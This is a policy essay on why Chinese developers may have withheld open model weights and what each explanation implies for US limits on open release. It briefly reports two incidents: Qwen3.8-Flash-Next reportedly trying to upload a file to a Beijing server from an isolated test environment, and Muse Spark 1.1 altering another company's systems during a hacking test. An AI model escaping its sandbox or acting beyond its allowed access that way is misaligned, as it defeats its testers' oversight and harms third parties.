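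Alibaba's changes to Qwen4-Max's training show that it was worried about misuse, but they don't explain why it withheld the model's weights. Stan reports that the company removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills and kept data on finding and fixing software flaws. It also trained the model to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Moonshot and Tencent took similar steps on hacking and then published their weights. If danger had been Alibaba's reason, it could have said which risk remained after the changes, but it does not seem to have done so.

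Avoiding close study by outsiders is a possible motive that is not on the list, but it does not convincingly explain why Alibaba closed the large Qwen4 model. After an embarrassing test in October, Alibaba still published a small Qwen4 model, which outsiders can study just as closely. Stan relays a statement by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing while running in an isolated test environment.

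Export control is harder to dismiss as an explanation for November than for the spring. The three companies Reuters had named in MOFCOM's talks were also the three with closed flagships at the start of December. If the probability of that match were 0.3 under export control and 0.05 by coincidence, the odds of export control against revenue would rise sixfold, from 20:55 to about 2:1. But the companies' size could explain both the invitations and the closures. If that raised the probability of the match without export control to 0.2, revenue would still be nearly twice as likely as export control.

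The launch date is weaker evidence than it seems. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the day after comments on the draft closed, but Stan notes that a limited preview had opened on 11 November, while the ministry was still accepting comments.

Revenue is therefore the best single explanation for Alibaba's conduct over the year. But the record contains little evidence on three of the eight indicators (research papers, licence filings, and staff and computing), and an analyst who already knows what happened can choose likelihoods that make the method look good. It would be fairer to test the method by writing down the likelihoods now, before Z.ai decides what to do with GLM-5.4.

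### When several causes operate

Bayes' rule in this simple form assumes that exactly one explanation is true, but companies often have several reasons for what they do. The five explanations also mix motives, such as revenue and danger, with export control, which is a tool a government can use for several purposes. In answers published by CCTV News, the ministry's spokesperson justified controls on malicious-code technology partly by the harm non-state groups could do with it. If MOFCOM refused a licence for a model that was very good at hacking, the export control and danger explanations would both be correct.

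A company may also withhold a model for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose publishing would bring it benefits worth $100 million, but would also lose it $60 million in sales and create regulatory trouble that it considers as bad as losing $50 million. The company withholds the model because the two costs together exceed the benefits. It would publish if either were removed, so neither is the sole cause. Similarly, a 62% probability for export control as the explanation does not mean that export control supplied 62% of the motive.

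One solution is to add the most likely combination as a separate explanation. Suppose the official in the worked example assigns 45% to revenue alone, 15% to export control alone, and 15% to the two together, leaving the others unchanged. If a joint stop has a likelihood of 0.5 under the combination, observing one raises export control alone to 35% and the combination to 29%. The chance that export control plays some part is then 64%, and for many decisions that total matters more than the probability of any single cause.

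A halt can also continue for a different reason from the one that started it. A company might withhold a model's weights in March because it wants revenue, then keep withholding them in September because a new rule requires permission to publish. Evidence from March would explain the first decision but would be of little help in working out how to end the halt. Officials should ask separately why the companies stopped and why they have not resumed, and reassess the explanations when the rules, the models or the companies' finances change.

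MOFCOM's spokesperson has said the ministry will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. If companies began publishing two-year-old models soon after such a revision, that would be evidence that export controls had kept those models closed. If they published them without any change in the rules, a commercial or safety motive would be more likely.

### Expecting Beijing to reason like Washington

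Every likelihood in these calculations depends on assumptions about how Chinese companies and officials behave. American officials know their own system much better, so they may unconsciously assume that China's works the same way. In 2026 the US government and American companies restricted foreign access to the best American models, partly because of the models' hacking ability. American officials might naturally assume that a Chinese halt meant China had built a model comparable to Mythos and responded in the same way.

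Chinese policy has not closely followed the American example. In July Trivium China reasonably argued that Beijing had its own reason to want controls, because people without access to the best American models could use a strong open Chinese one to attack China. But the October draft offered easy licences for open releases and let foreigners keep using Chinese models online, whereas Anthropic had stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 online. An official who filled in the table by assuming that China would copy the American approach would have set the likelihood of continued API access under export control far too low.

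More broadly, Webster objects to asking why Beijing has not banned open weights, because people who ask this assume there was a good reason to expect a ban. He compares them with American scholars who kept asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer, and recommends studying how Chinese politics works instead of why it differs from expectations.

The two governments do have some things in common. MOFCOM says it consulted international practice for its draft, and the draft's compute threshold matches an earlier American one. AsiaOne reported in October that the two governments had recently set up a dialogue and a channel to communicate about incidents involving advanced AI. They may reason similarly, but an analyst would need evidence of it in each case.

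Jervis (1968) proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that governments tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. He mentions in a footnote that Democrats and Republicans in the US House of Representatives each tend to think the other party is more disciplined. An official who made the same mistake would see three Chinese developers' unrelated decisions to stop publishing weights as one policy, and would overestimate the likelihood of every explanation that involves the state.

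Jervis also thought that when another state does something unwelcome, governments usually attribute it to that state's internal motives and underestimate their own part in it. US officials would therefore be slow to consider that their own sanctions had made open release unprofitable for Moonshot or DeepSeek. Listing American policy as evidence to examine from the start would make that possibility harder to overlook.

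Different parts of the US government may also notice different evidence. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests affect which signs of an adversary's intentions observers find credible. Defence analysts might concentrate on military contracts, for example, while trade officials look first at licences. Each group could then become more confident by studying the indicators it already preferred. If each group filled in the same table separately, comparing their likelihoods would show where they disagreed.

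During the first two weeks after a Chinese model's launch, before the normal release date has passed, a company that plans to publish the weights usually looks the same as one that has decided to keep them. Jervis uses a case from 1940 to show how people take evidence as confirmation of their view when it would also support another. British and Norwegian observers detected German ships heading towards Norway, but expected them to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway.

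## What each explanation would mean for US limits on open release

Many Americans who oppose limits on open weights argue that limits would achieve little while anyone can download a comparable Chinese model. If the US government stopped an American company from publishing a model that was good at hacking, a criminal could use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. A Chinese halt would weaken this argument whatever its cause, because the best new American models would eventually have no public Chinese equivalent. But the cause would affect which limits, if any, the halt could justify.

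### Marginal risk

The argument depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, built a July 2024 report around the idea. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

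- it is greater than the risk from similar models with private weights;
- it is greater than the risk from smaller models and from other technology, such as search engines;
- it goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

Chinese models matter to this calculation because they are among the strongest whose weights are already public. People who use the argument often leave out NTIA's warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

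Suppose an American company plans to publish a model that completes 70% of a set of hacking tasks (these figures are invented). If the best public Chinese model completes 68%, the release adds little to what attackers can already download. But if Chinese developers had stopped publishing a year earlier, when their best model completed 45%, the same release would give attackers much more than they could download before.

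Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessors would remain available after a halt, so limits on releasing weaker American models would still achieve little. People could also keep improving the old Chinese models with further training and better tools, and developers in other countries might publish stronger models.

The added risk also depends on the attacker. Chinese intelligence agencies could probably still use a model that a Chinese company had withheld, so a new American open model would add less to their abilities than to a criminal gang's.

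NTIA applied the same test to benefits. After a halt, a hospital that wanted to run a strong model on its own computers would have fewer to choose from, so a new American open model would be more useful to it. A halt would therefore increase both the marginal risk and the marginal benefit of American open releases. An official who counted only the risk would overestimate the case for limits.

### Current US policy

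NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them for now, and to keep the option of restricting some kinds later. In 2024 NTIA believed that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than people could already find online. It also saw a problem with waiting for proof of danger, which might appear only after somebody had published the model. It suggested watching the best closed models for early warning, because open ones would probably match them within months or years.

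The Trump administration has been friendlier to open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish them and left the decision to each developer. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, notes that the US government sees geostrategic value in advanced open models.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. The White House showed companies its testing framework on 4 August. According to Xinhua, citing American media reports, the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and companies submit them voluntarily. An open model might still face review later if it made a leap in capability. Hess (2026) adds in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to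 publish the framework.

Other measures in 2026 also placed few limits on open weights. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security omitted open-weight AI.

Policy on Chinese open models is less settled. The legal website Lawfare reports that the options under discussion include making companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put any developer on the Entity List over allegations that Chinese companies had copied American models by training on their outputs. It had relied on narrower steps, such as limits on government purchases.

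### What each cause would support

For US policy, the five explanations differ mainly in how long a halt would last, whether it would hide Chinese capabilities, and whether it would reveal a danger that American developers will also face.

| Explanation | Likely length of the halt | Hidden capability | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Possibly only months | Unlikely, since the model is on sale | None implied |
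| CAC pressure | Until companies know what will satisfy the regulator | Unlikely | Little, if the concern is content |
| Export control | Until the ministries change the rules, perhaps years | Possible if online access ends too | Only if the rule targets a dangerous ability |
| Military or intelligence use | Indefinite | Likely | Possible, but outsiders would not learn of it |
| Danger | Until the developer fixes the model or a rival publishes an equal one | Unlikely if the developer publishes its tests | Likely |

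If Chinese companies had stopped publishing weights because they wanted revenue, the halt would be a poor basis for lasting US limits. Alibaba closed, opened and closed again its leading models within about eight months, and a federal rule can take longer than that to write. A rule justified by the lack of open Chinese alternatives could be out of date before it took effect.

A halt for commercial reasons would give some support to a different American argument about open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article from the International Center for Law & Economics, discusses the views of Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI. Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better ones. If Moonshot and DeepSeek closed their models because they couldn't recover the cost of training, that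 would be evidence that open release alone does not pay for frontier models. But a company may be able to fund them another way. Nvidia, for example, is expanding its Nemotron family of open models in the hope of selling more chips. Even if open release loses money, that is not a reason for the government to forbid it.

CAC pressure would give even less support for US limits. If the regulator's concern was banned political content, American officials would learn nothing from the halt about hacking or weapons, and the First Amendment would prevent them from limiting models over political content. The main effect on the United States might be a shortage of new small models, because a halt meant to protect censorship would probably include those. American developers could supply them, and one more small model usually adds little risk. If the CAC had instead acted because criminals were retraining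 open models for attacks, American officials should treat the halt as a judgement that open models are dangerous.

An export control would show that Beijing considers its models valuable, but not that they are dangerous. Some US officials might still want to restrict American models in return. But China's rule would probably let Chinese companies keep using the withheld models through hosted services. A US ban on publishing weights would take models away from American hospitals and universities that need to run them privately, so it could hurt Americans more than China's rule would hurt Chinese users.

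In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. For a closed model, one chokepoint is the developer's service. The Commerce Department used it in June when it required licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer control access to the model through its service.

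A Chinese export control would also weaken the common claim that the United States should not regulate AI because China won't. A July article in Lawfare called this claim a fallacy. The claim would be much harder to defend if the Chinese state ordered its own companies to give up open release, but it would be unaffected if they stopped for commercial reasons.

Evidence of military or intelligence use would alarm Washington most, but it would support limits on American open release less than many officials might expect. If the PLA had a secret model stronger than anything public, an American open model would add little to its abilities. The better responses would be to collect more intelligence, defend American networks better and reconsider which chips China can buy. Limits would make more sense if the PLA's secret models were weak or specialised and American weights could provide the abilities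 they lacked. Officials would need separate evidence of that.

A halt would directly support US limits only if Chinese developers stopped publishing because they judged a model dangerous, since American developers use similar methods and could produce a model with the same ability. Even then, the limits should cover only that ability. If DeepSeek withheld a model because it could break into bank networks, that would justify testing American models for the same skill before publication, but not restricting a model that only translates documents.

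American officials might also learn less from the warning than they expected, because American laboratories are ahead and would probably have encountered the danger first. Officials would learn most if the Chinese developers stopped because they had discovered something specific to publishing weights, such as how easily users could restore an ability the developer had tried to remove.

### How Americans would argue about a halt

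People who already want limits would probably say that a halt had removed the main excuse for not imposing them. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to test them like closed ones and ban any that fail. One example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a hacking test after an outside testing company's setup error let it reach the internet. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing a model less rigorously when anyone will be able to download it.

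Critics reply that users can remove the safeguards the tests require, and that a ban would stop law-abiding Americans, but not criminals abroad, from downloading the files. MacCarthy answers that users can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. Governments also ban guns and child pornography even though some people break those laws. Most people get open models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, which US law can regulate.

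The point about servers is fairly strong for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run at home, but weak for one that fits on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach foreign companies and data centres, and proposes cooperating with China to address this. A halt would solve part of the problem without an agreement, since there would be no new Chinese weights to undercut an American ban. The ban's effectiveness would then depend on Chinese developers continuing to withhold their weights.

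Opponents of limits would have to change their case. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions". Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reports that the signatories think such restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems. More than 230 other companies and organisations had joined the warning by September. In August, Just Security similarly argued that closing American models would spread Chinese ones without slowing China's progress, because most governments, universities and start-ups can't train their own models and will build on open ones.

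After a halt, US limits on open release would have fewer Chinese systems to drive users to, though the old ones would remain attractive for a while. Opponents of the limits could instead describe the halt as an opening for American companies. Many users of the Chinese models that were popular on OpenRouter in July would eventually want a newer downloadable model. They could turn to Nvidia's Nemotron or to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, which released an open model that month, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. If American models replaced the Chinese ones, foreign businesses would build products around American technology.

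Supporters of open release also say that it helps defenders. The International Center for Law & Economics wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Opponents see danger in that spread because criminals get the tools too. A halt would not settle this disagreement, but its cause would affect how long American companies had without new Chinese open frontier models to compete with. After a commercial halt, they might have only a few months before Moonshot or Alibaba started publishing again, while a lasting Chinese export control would give them years.

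Trump would probably find the commercial opportunity more appealing. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he agreed to an AI alert system with Xi in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### The costs of two errors

If US officials mistook a business decision to stop publishing weights for militarization, they might put Moonshot on the Entity List, forbid American hosts to pay it royalties and restrict American open models as well. The loss of royalties could turn a temporary halt in publishing into a lasting one. Beijing might also retaliate, as it did in June after the Pentagon's listings. If Chinese companies nevertheless resumed publishing, the US restrictions on open models would have held back their American competitors.

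This mistake could also make later evidence harder to interpret. If Chinese companies stopped selling API access after US sanctions, an official who already suspected a military programme might take their withdrawal as confirmation. Just Security warned that treating open AI mainly as a form of national power could encourage a reckless arms race. Some risk of that already exists. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using.

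The opposite error is to mistake a security decision for a business one. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights because of a dangerous ability, US officials might see only a chance to win customers and let an American company publish a model with the same ability. Nobody could then recall the weights. If the developers stopped because of secret military work, the United States might be slow to protect its networks or to notice that public tests no longer showed how far China had advanced. The harm would then come mostly from poor preparation, and limits on American open models would do little to prevent it.

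Officials have good reason to be cautious, because they can lift a limit later but have no way to recall published weights. But that reason alone would justify never publishing any model whose safety was in doubt. Limits can also do lasting harm, since a start-up that closes during a two-year ban does not return when the ban ends.

A simple calculation shows how the length of a limit affects the choice. Let L be the loss from a limit that turns out to be unnecessary, and D the loss from failing to impose one when the danger is real, each compared with making the right decision. If p is the probability that the danger is real, a limit has the lower expected loss when

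p > L ÷ (L + D)

Suppose D is 100 and a six-month pause on publishing the strongest models would cause a loss of 10 if it proved unnecessary. The pause is worthwhile if p is above about 9%. A five-year ban that would cause a loss of 80 if unnecessary is worthwhile only if p is above about 44%. These numbers are invented, but a short limit generally requires less confidence than a long one.

The 4% in the earlier worked example was the probability that danger explained the Chinese halt, so using it as p would be a mistake. An American model could be dangerous even if every Chinese company had closed its models to make money. Officials therefore need evidence about the American model as well as about China's motives.

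### What officials could do before deciding

If the withheld Chinese model were available through an API, officials could start by testing it, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. But because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the agencies could run only some of their usual tests, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability was less certain than their estimates for other models. In April, by contrast, CAISI (2026) had compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, with the frontier in five areas and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

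API tests have other weaknesses. The developer might recognise the testers and give them a weaker version of the model, so it would be sensible to buy access through several ordinary accounts in different countries. Testers also can't freely retrain the model to see what it would do without its safeguards. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability than a good score is that it has one. If the model hacked well, officials would know that the developer was selling access to that ability, which would make it less likely that the weights were withheld for a secret programme or because the model was judged extremely dangerous.

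Officials could also ask Beijing about a halt. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MOFCOM, which runs the export licences that could cause a halt, announced the dialogue on the Chinese side. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

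The dialogue is better suited to questions about a halt than the incident channel, because a company that declines to publish weights has not caused an incident. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, which would give American officials an occasion to ask why a Chinese company had withheld one. It is also unclear how the incident channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

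American officials would learn more by asking Chinese officials specific questions, because a general one would probably get a general answer about safety and development. They could ask which ability had caused concern, whether MOFCOM had refused a licence, and whether smaller models faced the same restriction, then check parts of the answer through API tests and later releases. China would have some reason to be open about a hacking danger, because both countries need time to fix their software. It would have little reason to admit to a military programme, so a denial would be almost no evidence that there wasn't one. Chinese officials might also ask what the White House's unpublished testing framework requires, and if American officials refused to explain it, they could hardly expect full answers to their own questions.

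US officials could also look for the effect of licences by watching whether developers start to miss announced release dates once the final catalogue takes effect. American cloud companies that had agreed to host a Chinese model might hear about a delay before the public did, and officials could ask them what reason the developer had given.

Meanwhile, the government could test the strongest American open models before their developers publish them. The White House has already kept the option of reviewing an open model that makes a leap in capability. It could use that option now for the models whose release would add the most risk, those that clearly exceed Kimi K3.1 Pro in hacking or biology, and let developers publish weaker models without review. This would do much less harm than a ban, and officials could begin before they knew why the Chinese companies had stopped publishing.
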